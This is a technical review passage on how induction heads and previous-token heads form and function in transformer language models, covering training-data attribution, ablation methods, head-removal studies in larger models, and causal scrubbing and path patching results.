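Small networks on artificial tasks allow precise interventions, but they leave open whether the same things happen with real text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* keeps the ordinary architecture and changes what the model reads. The study retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and estimated how much each training text contributed to a chosen head. For a text $z$, the estimate is

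$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f,$$

calculated over that head's weights alone. Here $-\nabla\mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction in which training on the text pushes the weights, $\nabla f$ is the direction that would make the head better at its job, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for how sensitive the loss is to each weight. For a previous-token head, $f$ is its attention to the previous token in random sequences. For an induction head, it is how far the head's output raises the logit of the token it should copy.

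The texts that most helped induction heads form were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. Texts that helped one induction head usually helped other induction heads, but mostly not other kinds of head.

Influence scores are estimates, so the study tested them by retraining. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, it scored about a million texts from the period when induction heads form and selected the top 100,000. Ignoring the selected texts during training delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen texts had little effect. The method also worked for previous-token heads. In both cases the heads eventually reached similar scores whatever the intervention, so the selected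 texts mainly affected the timing.

The influential texts were spread evenly over training, so the study also tested whether a text's timing mattered by replacing the influential texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later. All of these replacements worked better than random ones. Induction scores also kept rising when the study ignored a random 95% of the texts during the window. This "non-trivial increase", as the paper calls it, doesn't show that the heads formed fully, but it makes it very unlikely that a few special texts trigger the change. With 1,024 texts per update, about 51 were still used each time, and evidently even that few contain enough repetition to move the weights towards induction.

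When the interventions made induction heads form earlier or later, the in-context learning score shifted with them. The paper presents this as direct causal evidence but accepts that a hidden common cause remains possible. That possibility seems serious to me because repetitive text could teach a model any mechanism that exploits repetition, not only induction heads.

The study compared its selected texts with a control group matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other things, and the selected texts had a stronger effect on induction scores. This suggests that simple repetition doesn't fully explain the effect, but the intervention changes the data, so it may affect more than the heads.

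Testing the link between the two kinds of head requires a different experiment. Researchers could use the same method to delay only the previous-token heads and see whether the induction heads also form late.

### Heads that form without being needed

Induction scores are fairly easy to raise by changing the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used artificial texts modelled on the influential ones to raise the score from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508 to 0.558 in the largest. A higher score does not establish that the model uses the extra induction.

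Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, with or without short copying exercises mixed in. Each exercise had 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens again, either in the same order or reversed. Another set of models got both kinds. At the start of training, an exercise came before half of the ordinary texts on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size had the same number of updates.

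At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made strong induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. But at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on ordinary text had the earlier and higher peaks. At every size, reversed exercises produced almost no heads that scored well for backward copying.

The exercises did not reliably improve performance when the prompt included a few worked examples. On 14 standard benchmarks, the averages hardly differed. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the smaller models did about equally well with or without the exercises, and the largest did best without them. The exercises also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, though the gap narrowed with model size. They may therefore have failed to help partly because they displaced ordinary text from the training data.

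Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage change in the average score on the 19 simple tasks, with induction heads removed and then with random heads removed:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
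| With same-order exercises | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed exercises | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With a mixture of both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads in every model, and the damage was greatest in the models trained only on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that ordinary training concentrates induction in a few heads that the model depends on, while the exercises spread it over more heads.

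The comparison between training methods is less reliable than it looks. Removing random heads improved the smallest ordinary model by 17%, which suggests the results are very noisy. If we subtract the effect of random removal, the ordinary model with 0.5 billion parameters loses 10.4 percentage points and the one with same-order exercises loses 14.1, which reverses their order. The "top 2%" is also misleading, because these models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer and the method always removes at least one. It therefore removed exactly one head from every layer, including layers with no real induction head.

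A head's induction score measures its attention, not how much the model would lose without it. Suppose that a correct token and one rival would have equal logits without any induction heads. In one model, a single head raises the correct token's logit by 6. In another, three heads raise it by 2 each. Both models give the correct token a probability of 99.8%. Removing the single head reduces this to 50%, but removing one of the three reduces it only to 98.2%. All four heads could have perfect induction scores.

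Singh and colleagues' network behaved much like the model with three heads. Its strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy with all the other second-layer heads switched off, and those heads also reached about 98% without it. Measuring only the damage from removing the strongest head could therefore make it seem unimportant.

Spare heads are one possible reason, but a head may also attend to the right token and write little that later layers use. Or the model may have another way to get the answer, such as facts stored in its MLP layers, which could explain why scores on the standard benchmarks barely changed. Removing all the strong induction heads together would help to separate these cases. Performance should fall sharply if the heads are backups for one another, but change little if the model has another way to get the answer.

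## Removing heads from a trained model

Ablation removes a head from a trained model to test whether the model relies on it. The result depends heavily on how the head is removed, and one common method can't detect what previous-token heads contribute to induction.

### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

Olsson and colleagues describe two versions. A full ablation takes one run of the model:

1. Run the model as usual up to the chosen head.
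2. Replace that head's output with zeros at every position.
3. Let every later layer compute from the altered residual stream, which may change where its heads attend.

A pattern-preserving ablation takes two runs:

1. Run the intact model and save every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the model again with zeros in place of the chosen head's output, and force every head to use its saved pattern.

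In the second version, later heads keep their original attention patterns, and only what they copy can change. This makes attention-only models much easier to analyse, because the ablation then subtracts exactly the terms of the logits that pass through the chosen head, apart from a final rescaling.

The drawback shows up in the worked example of A B C A after a start token, with the induction head's matching weights multiplied by five:

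| Head removed | Attention patterns | Induction head's attention to B | Token it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Free | 97% | B |
| Previous-token head | Free | 20% | A |
| Previous-token head | Held | 97% | B |
| Induction head | Free or held | 97% | None |

Without the previous-token head's output, the induction head spreads its attention evenly over the five positions. Two of them contain A, so the induction head raises the model's score for A. If the researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the induction head keeps the attention that the previous-token head made possible, and removing the previous-token head seems to have no effect.

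The same thing happened in the small network that Singh and colleagues trained. Removing its three previous-token heads did almost no harm when the second layer kept its original attention patterns. A pattern-preserving ablation can therefore show that an induction head matters, but it will show almost no contribution to induction from a previous-token head, even if induction depends on that head.

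### What to put in the head's place

Zero is the simplest replacement for a head's output, but later layers may never receive that value in normal use. Suppose a head adds 5 to some direction of the residual stream on every text, and a neuron in a later MLP layer outputs $\max(0,\, h + s - 5)$, where $h$ is the head's contribution and $s$ is a signal of −1 or 1 from elsewhere. Normally $h = 5$, so the neuron passes the signal on by outputting 0 when $s = -1$ and 1 when $s = 1$. Setting $h = 0$ makes the neuron output 0 in both cases, so the ablation blocks the signal even though the head's output carried no information.

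Mean ablation avoids this problem by replacing the head's output with its average over many texts. In the example the average is 5, so nothing changes, which is the right result for a head whose output is always the same. But an average may also be unlike any real output. An induction head copies a different token each time, so its average output is a faint mixture of all of them.

Resampled replacement swaps a head's output for the output the same head produced on another text, chosen at random. The later layers then get a realistic vector that contains the wrong information. Suppose three tokens would have equal logits without the induction head, and the head raises the correct one by 6. The intact model gives the correct token a probability of 99.5%. Replacing the head's output with zeros reduces that probability to 33%. If the resampled output instead raises one of the other two tokens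 by 6, the correct token's probability falls to 0.25%. Resampling therefore measures the harm done by wrong information, which can be much greater than the harm done by removing the head's information.

Whichever replacement they use, researchers usually remove the same number of other heads from the same layers as a control, because layers differ in how much they affect the output.

### The 2022 ablations

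Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations on their small models, removing one head at a time and repeating the procedure throughout training. The six small attention-only models have 252 heads in total, and removing each head at 200 snapshots would alone account for 50,400 ablations. For each ablation, the team measured the loss on 10,000 texts and recorded how much the in-context learning score changed.

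In the attention-only models, ablations showed that almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In-context learning in these models must depend on attention heads of some kind, because the only path to the logits that bypasses them uses the current token alone.

The team also checked whether removing a head undoes the phase change. They listed how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, scaled the list to length 1, and took its dot product with the changes that the ablation caused. To take two tokens and invented figures, suppose the phase change lowered the loss on "leys" by 3 nats and raised the loss on "Potter" by 1. If removing a head raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 0.5, the result is

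$$\frac{(-3)(2) + (1)(-0.5)}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} \approx -2.1.$$

A negative value means the ablation moves the predictions back towards what they were before the phase change. Induction heads had negative values. This is better evidence than the shared timing alone, because it connects the same heads to the predictions that changed.

Removing most of the other heads increased the in-context learning score, probably because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or by copying. When removing a head weakens the general knowledge, copying can partly compensate, especially late in the text, where there is more to copy from. Suppose the loss is 3.2 nats at the 50th token and 2.8 at the 500th, and removing a head raises these to 3.5 and 3.0. The model is worse at both positions, but its score has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. The score alone is therefore a poor measure of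 damage.

The conclusions are weaker for models with MLP layers. Removing a head can disable a neuron that depends on its usual output, as in the example above, or a neuron may draw on two heads and still work reasonably well with either one alone. The effects of removing heads one at a time then don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Olsson and colleagues rate their causal evidence in these models as strong for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only medium for the claim that they account for most of it.

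The team also found exceptions they could not explain. In their six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads moves the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In their six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that is not an induction head has an effect that looks much like reversing the phase change.

The researchers ran no ablations on their full-scale models because these would have required too much computation. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each run takes longer. By the paper's estimate, the total computation grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing every head in the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much computation as in the 13-million-parameter one.

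All the ablations shown in the 2022 paper are pattern-preserving. It refers readers to the appendix for the full ablations, but no section there reports them. The results are therefore good evidence that small models rely on induction heads, but almost no evidence about whether those heads rely on previous-token heads.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all the heads in each model by prefix-matching score and removed the top 1% or 3%, roughly 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama and 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2. They used mean ablation and, as a control, removed random heads from the same layers.

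Their main tasks gave the model a few labelled examples and asked it to label a new one. In the repetition task, for instance, "X H X H" gets the label "Foo" because two letters repeat, and a random string such as "Z E W F" gets "Bar". The recursion task uses strings like "V D D D", and the centre-embedding task strings like "X B V B X". Guessing is right half the time. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies (%) were:

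| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama, centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| InternLM2, repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, recursion | 88.5 | 70.3 | 87.1 | 67.5 | 85.1 |
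| InternLM2, centre-embedding | 75.3 | 60.1 | 74.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was about 32 percentage points in Llama and 18 points in InternLM2. Removing 3% of InternLM2's heads caused a 36-point drop on a harder task with four labels. The random controls caused much smaller drops in every row, which is strong evidence that both models rely on heads with high prefix-matching scores.

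It is less clear what the induction heads contribute. They may detect that "X H X H" is a repeating string, or other components may detect this and the induction heads may only retrieve the label that followed similar strings. At the end of one prompt, the highest-scoring head in Llama attended mostly to the earlier labels, especially the correct one, which is consistent with both explanations.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model improved on ordinary language tasks when given ten examples instead of none. Removing the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores cut this improvement by 63.8% when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On movie reviews, removing the same induction heads cut the improvement by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On hate speech detection, removing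 the induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

They also ran a narrower test called attention knockout, which leaves the head in place but stops it from attending to chosen positions. They did this by setting the attention scores for those positions to minus infinity before the softmax. In the letter tasks, they blocked each label, line break and colon from attending to the tokens that had followed earlier labels, line breaks and colons. In tasks with pairs of words, such as a fruit followed by an animal, they also blocked each fruit from attending to the animals that had followed earlier fruits.

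If induction heads matter because of where they attend, knocking out their attention pattern should do about as much damage as removing them. This was mostly true in Llama, where the score for repetition with ten examples was 65.3% after knocking out the pattern in the top 1% of heads and 59.7% after removing those heads. In InternLM2, the knockout did more damage than removal. For the top 3% of heads, the score was 61.2% after the knockout and 72.5% after removal.

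Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on their usual pattern. The extra damage may have a simpler cause. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so blocking one position increases its attention to the others. If a head had put 0.90 on the target, 0.06 on the first token and 0.04 on an irrelevant word, blocking the target changes these weights to 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the head now copies the irrelevant word ten times as strongly. Knockout can therefore feed misleading information into the model, as resampling does. Blocking the same number of other positions in the same heads would be a useful control.

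Literal copying helps little when a token has had several different continuations. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such sequences, built by shuffling chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", each repeated many times. In the second chunk "c" leads to "a", but in the third it leads to "b", so the model has to identify the current chunk. In the harder sequences, these chunks form larger chunks that also repeat.

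Saanum and colleagues zeroed all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and got much worse but stayed above chance in the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect. So induction heads are necessary for this task too, even though simple copying cannot solve it. In every model, some of the later induction heads learned over the course of a sequence to attend to continuations from the right kind of chunk, while earlier ones attended to all continuations alike.

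The effect of removing induction heads is more gradual in other models. Bajaj and colleagues gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, this probability was 0.42% with the top induction head removed, 0.14% with ten and 0.02% with a hundred. In Mistral-7B it fell from 4.3% to 1.4% over the same range, though it rose at some points in between. In Llama it was below 0.07% throughout, so there was hardly any copying to reduce.

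The decline may be gradual because most heads in these models had similar induction scores, so the ranking may not identify the important ones. Crosbie and Shutova's scores divide the heads much more sharply, with only about 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B reaching 0.3.

### Removing previous-token heads

To test whether induction needs previous-token heads, one can remove them with later attention patterns free to change and see whether induction stops. Xu did this in three models with about a billion active parameters. The test sequences were the ones behind the selectivity ratios, with a single A B pair before the final A. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 sequences on which the model ranked B first:

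| Model | Previous-token heads removed | Intact | After removal | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05 | 0.00 | 4.40 |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

Induction almost disappeared, as the standard account predicts, but accuracy was very low even before the heads were removed. The intact OLMo model's 1.00% is 20 correct answers out of 2,000. That is far above chance, since there were almost 10,000 possible tokens, but the whole OLMo result is the loss of those 20 answers. The intact models failed on at least 95% of the sequences, probably because a single earlier pair among random tokens is a weak cue. Longer repeats would provide a stronger one.

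The control for OLMoE is also poor. Removing random heads lowered the model's accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 4.5, so most of the drop might have happened whichever heads Xu removed.

The previous-token experiment may also have had no matched control of its own. In a separate experiment, Xu removed the induction heads from the same models, three or four in each, and accuracy fell to 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.00%. The control figures for all three models are the same as those in the previous-token experiment, although the two experiments removed different numbers of heads from different layers. Xu explains the OLMoE control by referring to the layers that contain that model's induction heads.

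Control results can also vary a lot with the choice of random heads. When Xu repeated one of the induction controls in Pythia 1B with eight new random selections, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. The original selection had given 36.05%, and the intact model's accuracy was 4.05%. A single random selection is weak evidence when the range is this wide. In OLMo the range was only 0.75% to 1.95%.

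In OLMo and OLMoE, some heads belong to both the previous-token and induction groups. Removing these heads directly removes part of the induction group, so the drop in accuracy is not entirely due to missing previous-token information. Pythia 1B has no such overlap, so its result is the clearest of the three.

Removing a single previous-token head usually has a much smaller effect than removing a single induction head. In a model with 124 million parameters, Xu found that removing any one of three previous-token heads lowered accuracy by at most 1 point from 16.1%, while removing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 points.

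Saanum and colleagues removed a previous-token head in layer 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and examined the effect on an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, but it almost completely stopped selecting those from the right kind of chunk. They conclude that the previous-token head helps to carry information about the wider context, beyond the identity of one token. This seems plausible, since repeated one-step moves can carry information a long way. The induction head may still have attended to continuations because another previous-token head was already supplying the identity of each preceding token. Removing all the previous-token heads together would test this.

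### Shared jobs and spare heads

Removing heads one at a time underestimates the combined effect of heads that do the same job. Xu trained a model with 51 million parameters to look up a code word mentioned earlier in a text. Four heads in its first layer attended to the code word more than the layer's other heads did. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Removing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, from 84.3% to 15.1%. Removing four other heads from the same layer did not lower accuracy.

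Such a gap can arise because heads are redundant or because some heads compensate, changing what they do when another head is missing. GPT-2 small, for example, has backup heads that copy a name much more strongly when the heads that normally copy it are removed. A pattern-preserving ablation prevents part of this compensation, because the backup heads cannot change where they attend.

Layer normalisation can make a head seem less important than it is, even if no other head changes when it is removed. Suppose two induction heads each add 3 to the direction for "urs", and the rest of the residual stream has length 4 in other directions. After rescaling to length 1, the component in the "urs" direction is $6/\sqrt{6^2+4^2} = 0.83$. Without one of the heads it is $3/\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 0.60$. The head supplied half of the signal, but removing it reduces the rescaled component by only 28%.

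To see how much a few top heads carry between them, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a better measure than accuracy. Each prompt has 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and the induction gain is

$$G = \text{average loss on the first copy} - \text{average loss on the second copy}.$$

In GPT-2 small, the five heads that behave most clearly like induction heads accounted for 60.8% of this gain. Wang had also used the weights alone to sort the model's heads into strongly connected groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, and replacing all 30 heads' outputs with their averages eliminated 94.7% of the gain. Removing random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, eliminated a median of 1.9%.

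About two fifths of the copying in GPT-2 small remains without its five best-known induction heads. Wang describes the other 25 heads in the group as redundant machinery that has little effect head by head. Some may be weaker induction heads. Others may supply information that all the copying heads need, and so not be redundant. Removing the 25 while keeping the five would help distinguish these possibilities. Removing the whole group, which is over a fifth of the model's heads, could also damage the model generally, but the matched controls make that an unlikely explanation.

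Wang's result may reflect as much damage as Xu's, in which accuracy fell almost to zero, because the two results use different measures. Suppose the loss is 10.8 nats on the first copy and 0.8 on the second, a gain of 10. If an ablation destroys 60.8% of the gain by raising the second loss, that loss becomes 6.9 nats. The probability the model typically gives the right token falls from 45% to about 0.1%. The model would rarely rank that token first, so accuracy would be close to zero. But 0.1% is still about 50 times the probability it would give the token without any repetition, so an accuracy of zero doesn't show that all the induction has gone.

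Some heads seem to suppress copying. Bajaj and colleagues found that removing random heads made the models more likely to continue the repeated list in every case but one, and in Pythia 1B it sometimes raised accuracy several-fold. The smallest model that Sabry and Belz tested also improved when they removed random heads. If an intact model has some heads that promote copying and others that suppress it, the damage from removing an induction head depends on the strength of the suppressing heads as well as on what the removed head contributes.

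### Helpers and copiers

In Xu's two experiments, removing the previous-token heads and removing the induction heads both stopped induction, with nearly the same results. The accuracies alone don't show which group finds and copies the token and which supplies the information needed to find it. Ablation on a single task shows that a component is necessary for that task, but not what it does there.

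Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they study people with brain injuries. They look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first of two tasks but spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. If only one task suffers, it may just be harder or more easily disrupted. A double dissociation is much more difficult to explain that way.

A double dissociation is awkward to produce here, because the standard account says that one kind of head depends on the other. Any ordinary induction task should suffer when the previous-token heads go. However, the researcher can take that dependence away by holding the attention patterns fixed. The account then predicts:

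| Heads removed | Completing a split word that has not appeared before | Copying repeated random tokens | Copying with attention patterns held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Worse | Worse | Little change |
| Induction heads | Little change | Worse | Worse |

For the first task, the word should have at least three tokens, with the third depending on the first two. The model then needs to know the previous token but has nothing to copy. The first and last columns form the double dissociation. The experiment would have to remove each kind of head as a whole group, with matched controls, or spare heads could hide an effect.

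The larger-model ablations described above mostly fill in the middle column. Olsson and colleagues' pattern-preserving ablations support the entry for induction heads in the last column, at least in small models and on ordinary text. The crossed pattern that Singh and colleagues found in their small network comes from an artificial task, and it separates two groups of first-layer heads rather than separating previous-token heads from induction heads.

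According to *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads harms in-context learning less than removing function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. This suggests that function-vector heads matter more for such tasks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of head are specialised for different tasks. Showing that would also require a task on which induction heads matter more, and repeating random tokens is the obvious candidate.

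Even a clean double dissociation would not show that an induction head uses the previous-token head's output directly, because removing the previous-token head takes its output away from every later component. Testing the direct connection requires changing only what the induction head receives from the previous-token head, as *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* does.

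## Replacing one path at a time

In 2022 the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research tested what induction heads take from earlier heads by changing only the induction heads' inputs. Its researchers kept the inputs that are important according to the textbook account and replaced the rest with inputs from unrelated text. If the account were complete, the model would perform as well as before.

### Idealised attention patterns

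Adam Scherlis had already reported a milder test, in the comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. His group took a head in a two-layer attention-only model, replaced its attention pattern with the one its name implies, and left everything else alone. They compared the result with ablating the head:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{loss without the head} - \text{loss with the idealised pattern}}{\text{loss without the head} - \text{original loss}}.$$

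Making the previous-token head attend exactly one token back at every position recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, the idealised pattern attended to the first token of the text and to whatever followed an exact earlier copy of the current token, and this recovered about 65%. Letting the pattern also match the last two tokens, so that the second B in "A B C ... A B" attends to C, added another 10 percentage points.

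So the previous-token head's departures from its rule hardly affect the loss, while about a quarter of the induction head's effect depends on attention that neither matching rule describes. The comment is a single paragraph and doesn't give the losses or the number of models tested. The method also doesn't show where a pattern comes from, so it doesn't test the link between the heads.

### Keeping only the named inputs

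*Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general method behind Redwood's stricter test. Wherever an explanation of a network implies that certain information doesn't matter, the researcher swaps in the value that the network computes on another text, making all the permitted swaps at once. The team preferred these values to zeros because "this doesn't matter" usually means that a component carries no relevant information about this particular text, and rarely that it is idle.

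The textbook account makes three claims about what an induction head reads:

- Its queries come from the current token's own code.
- Its keys come from the previous-token head's record of the token before.
- Its values come from the code of the token it attends to.

Redwood tested these claims on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer. From the attention patterns, the researchers picked out one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They paired each text with one unrelated text. If a tilde marks whatever comes from the unrelated text, the induction heads computed

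$$q_i = W_Q(x_i + \tilde a_i), \qquad k_j = W_K(\tilde x_j + p_j + \tilde o_j), \qquad v_j = W_V(x_j + \tilde a_j),$$

leaving out layer normalisation. Here $x$ is a token's own code, $a$ is everything the first layer writes, $p_j$ is the previous-token head's record of the token at $j-1$, and $o$ is the rest of the first layer's output. Even $p_j$ is partly borrowed. The account holds that the previous-token head attends one token back whatever the text, so its attention weights came from the unrelated text too. The other second-layer heads read the original text as usual.

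These swaps would change nothing in the six-number example that gave B the highest score in A B C A, because its induction head reads only the inputs described in the account.

### Thirty-five per cent

The model's average loss was 0.160 on the tokens that the team chose for scoring. When both induction heads instead produced the outputs they would give on the unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The loss recovered by an explanation is the share of this rise that it undoes:

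$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - \text{loss with only the named inputs}}{0.213 - 0.160}.$$

With all three restrictions in place, the textbook account recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

Loss recovered can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it isn't a true fraction. The restricted model would score 119% if its loss were 0.150 and −13% if its loss were 0.220. A score of 35% therefore doesn't mean that the account describes 35% of the mechanism.

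Recovery was 90% when only the values were restricted, 79% when only the keys were, and 51% when only the queries were. The three shortfalls add up to 80 points, but restricting all three at once lowered recovery by only 65. One would expect this if the errors overlap, since correct values are of little use to a head that is already attending to the wrong place.

The account did worst on the queries, which it describes as independent of the previous-token head. In this model, the queries evidently depend on much of what the first layer writes.

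### What the simple account left out

The team then allowed the induction heads more inputs, step by step. The figures are percentages of loss recovered:

| Inputs allowed | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Plus first-layer heads, through their average attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Plus the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
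| Plus the real outputs of four first-layer heads | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Three of those heads idealised instead | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The first change accounts for first-layer heads that attend to the current position. Such a head writes a transformed copy of the current token, which an induction head can learn to read along with the original. The team therefore let through what all the first-layer heads write about the current token, for queries and values, and about the previous token, for keys. The attention weights still came from unrelated text, so an induction head could use a first-layer head's average attention pattern but not how that pattern changes with the actual text. This raised the total from 35% to 62%.

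The next experiment let queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, which raised the total to 76%. This was the smallest set of positions tried that captured nearly all of the benefit.

The remaining gap came largely from first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. At the third "Democratic" in a text, such a head might put a third of its attention on each copy. First-layer heads read only token codes, which are identical for the three copies, so the output is the same as if the head had attended only to the current token. Attention weights from an unrelated text might instead give the current position a weight of 0.3 and spread the other 0.7 over positions that contain other words. The test therefore destroys information that the head reliably supplies.

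Letting three such heads and the previous-token head run normally on the original text raised the total to 91%, but this version specifies very little about what those four heads do. In the last version, the team replaced the three copy-matching heads, for queries only, with idealised heads that attend only to the current token. They took the difference between the real and idealised outputs from the unrelated text, and returned to the earlier treatment of the keys. The total fell to 86%.

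The 86% is arguably the better result. An explanation that allowed every input would recover 100% without explaining anything, so the percentage means little unless we also know how much the explanation rules out.

### Why 99% and 79% do not conflict

In two experiments that test different claims, Scherlis found that exact previous-token attention recovers 99% of a head's effect and that keys built from the previous-token head alone recover 79%.

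Scherlis changed only where the previous-token head attends. The induction head's keys could still receive input from every other first-layer head and from the tokens themselves. The 79% comes from an experiment that removed all those other inputs. A previous-token head can attend to the previous token almost perfectly without being a later head's only input.

The percentages also have different denominators. Scherlis divided by the damage from ablating the previous-token head, including damage to anything else the model uses that head for. The scrubbing study divided by the damage from scrambling the induction heads, measured on tokens chosen to favour induction.

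The substitute attention also differed: Scherlis's was exact, while the scrubbing study's came from another text. The previous-token head in that study attends irregularly in some places. In "I've", where the tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe into two tokens, the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". Just after "a", it attends two tokens back, and on a full stop it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself. Borrowed attention puts these exceptions in the wrong places. When the team borrowed weights only from positions of the same type, regular or irregular, the figure for keys rose from 91% to 94%.

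### Matching more than one token

Suppose a text contains "it was so late" and then "I missed you so bad I missed you so". At the last "so", a head that matches only the current token gives "late" and "bad" equal attention if each match adds the same amount to the attention score, because both words followed "so". If a match on the token before "so", here "you", adds another 2 to the score for "bad", then "bad" gets 88% of the attention that the two words share.

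Elhage and colleagues had already described how a two-layer model could do this, so the finding was not a complete surprise. Redwood also asked some of the researchers from the in-context learning paper to guess how much loss the simple account would recover, and they were roughly right.

Scherlis's 10 points are clearer evidence for longer matches than the rise from 62% to 76%, because his group added a specific pattern, a match on two tokens. The scrubbing study let the heads use three tokens in any way. For example, the keys could now depend on the identity of B, so a head might copy some kinds of token more readily than others.

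*Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) gives a bound on how many layers such matching requires. It calls a head that matches $k$ preceding tokens a $k$th-order induction head. Under an assumption about the attention patterns, an attention-only transformer needs at least

$$\lceil 1 + \log_2(k-2) \rceil$$

layers to represent one when $k$ is 3 or more. The bound is two layers for a match of four tokens and four layers for a match of ten, so it does not rule out the three-token matches that Redwood's results suggest in a two-layer model.

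Some induction heads in larger models also seem to use the tokens before the match. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row, with the words of the third copy scrambled. Two of the four heads they illustrate almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy. That copy contained the same tokens as the others, so a head that matched only the current token should have attended to it too. This evidence comes from attention patterns alone and does not show which earlier heads supply the context.

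### The same test on all tokens

The 2022 study used tokens that favoured induction. The team listed tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts the next token better, on average, than word-pair statistics do, and scored the model only when the current token was on the list. They did not check whether induction was right in each case, so the sample includes its failures, but the sample leaves out most of the text that the heads process.

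Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, scored the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts. Their model is probably the one used in the 2022 study, because it has the same design and its previous-token and induction heads have the same numbers. The results are therefore a check on the scoring more than an independent replication.

They also changed the measure. The 2022 study compared average losses, which lets an improvement on one token hide damage on another. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, a text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", induction wrongly predicts "Folk", so weakening the induction heads improves the prediction of "Jazz". With invented losses:

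| Token | Original | Induction heads scrambled | Only the named inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeated word that induction gets right | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "Jazz", which induction gets wrong | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

By the averages, the explanation recovers 100%, although it reproduces neither prediction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead average the size of the change on each token, ignoring its direction:

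$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average } |\text{restricted loss} - \text{original loss}|}{\text{average } |\text{scrambled loss} - \text{original loss}|}.$$
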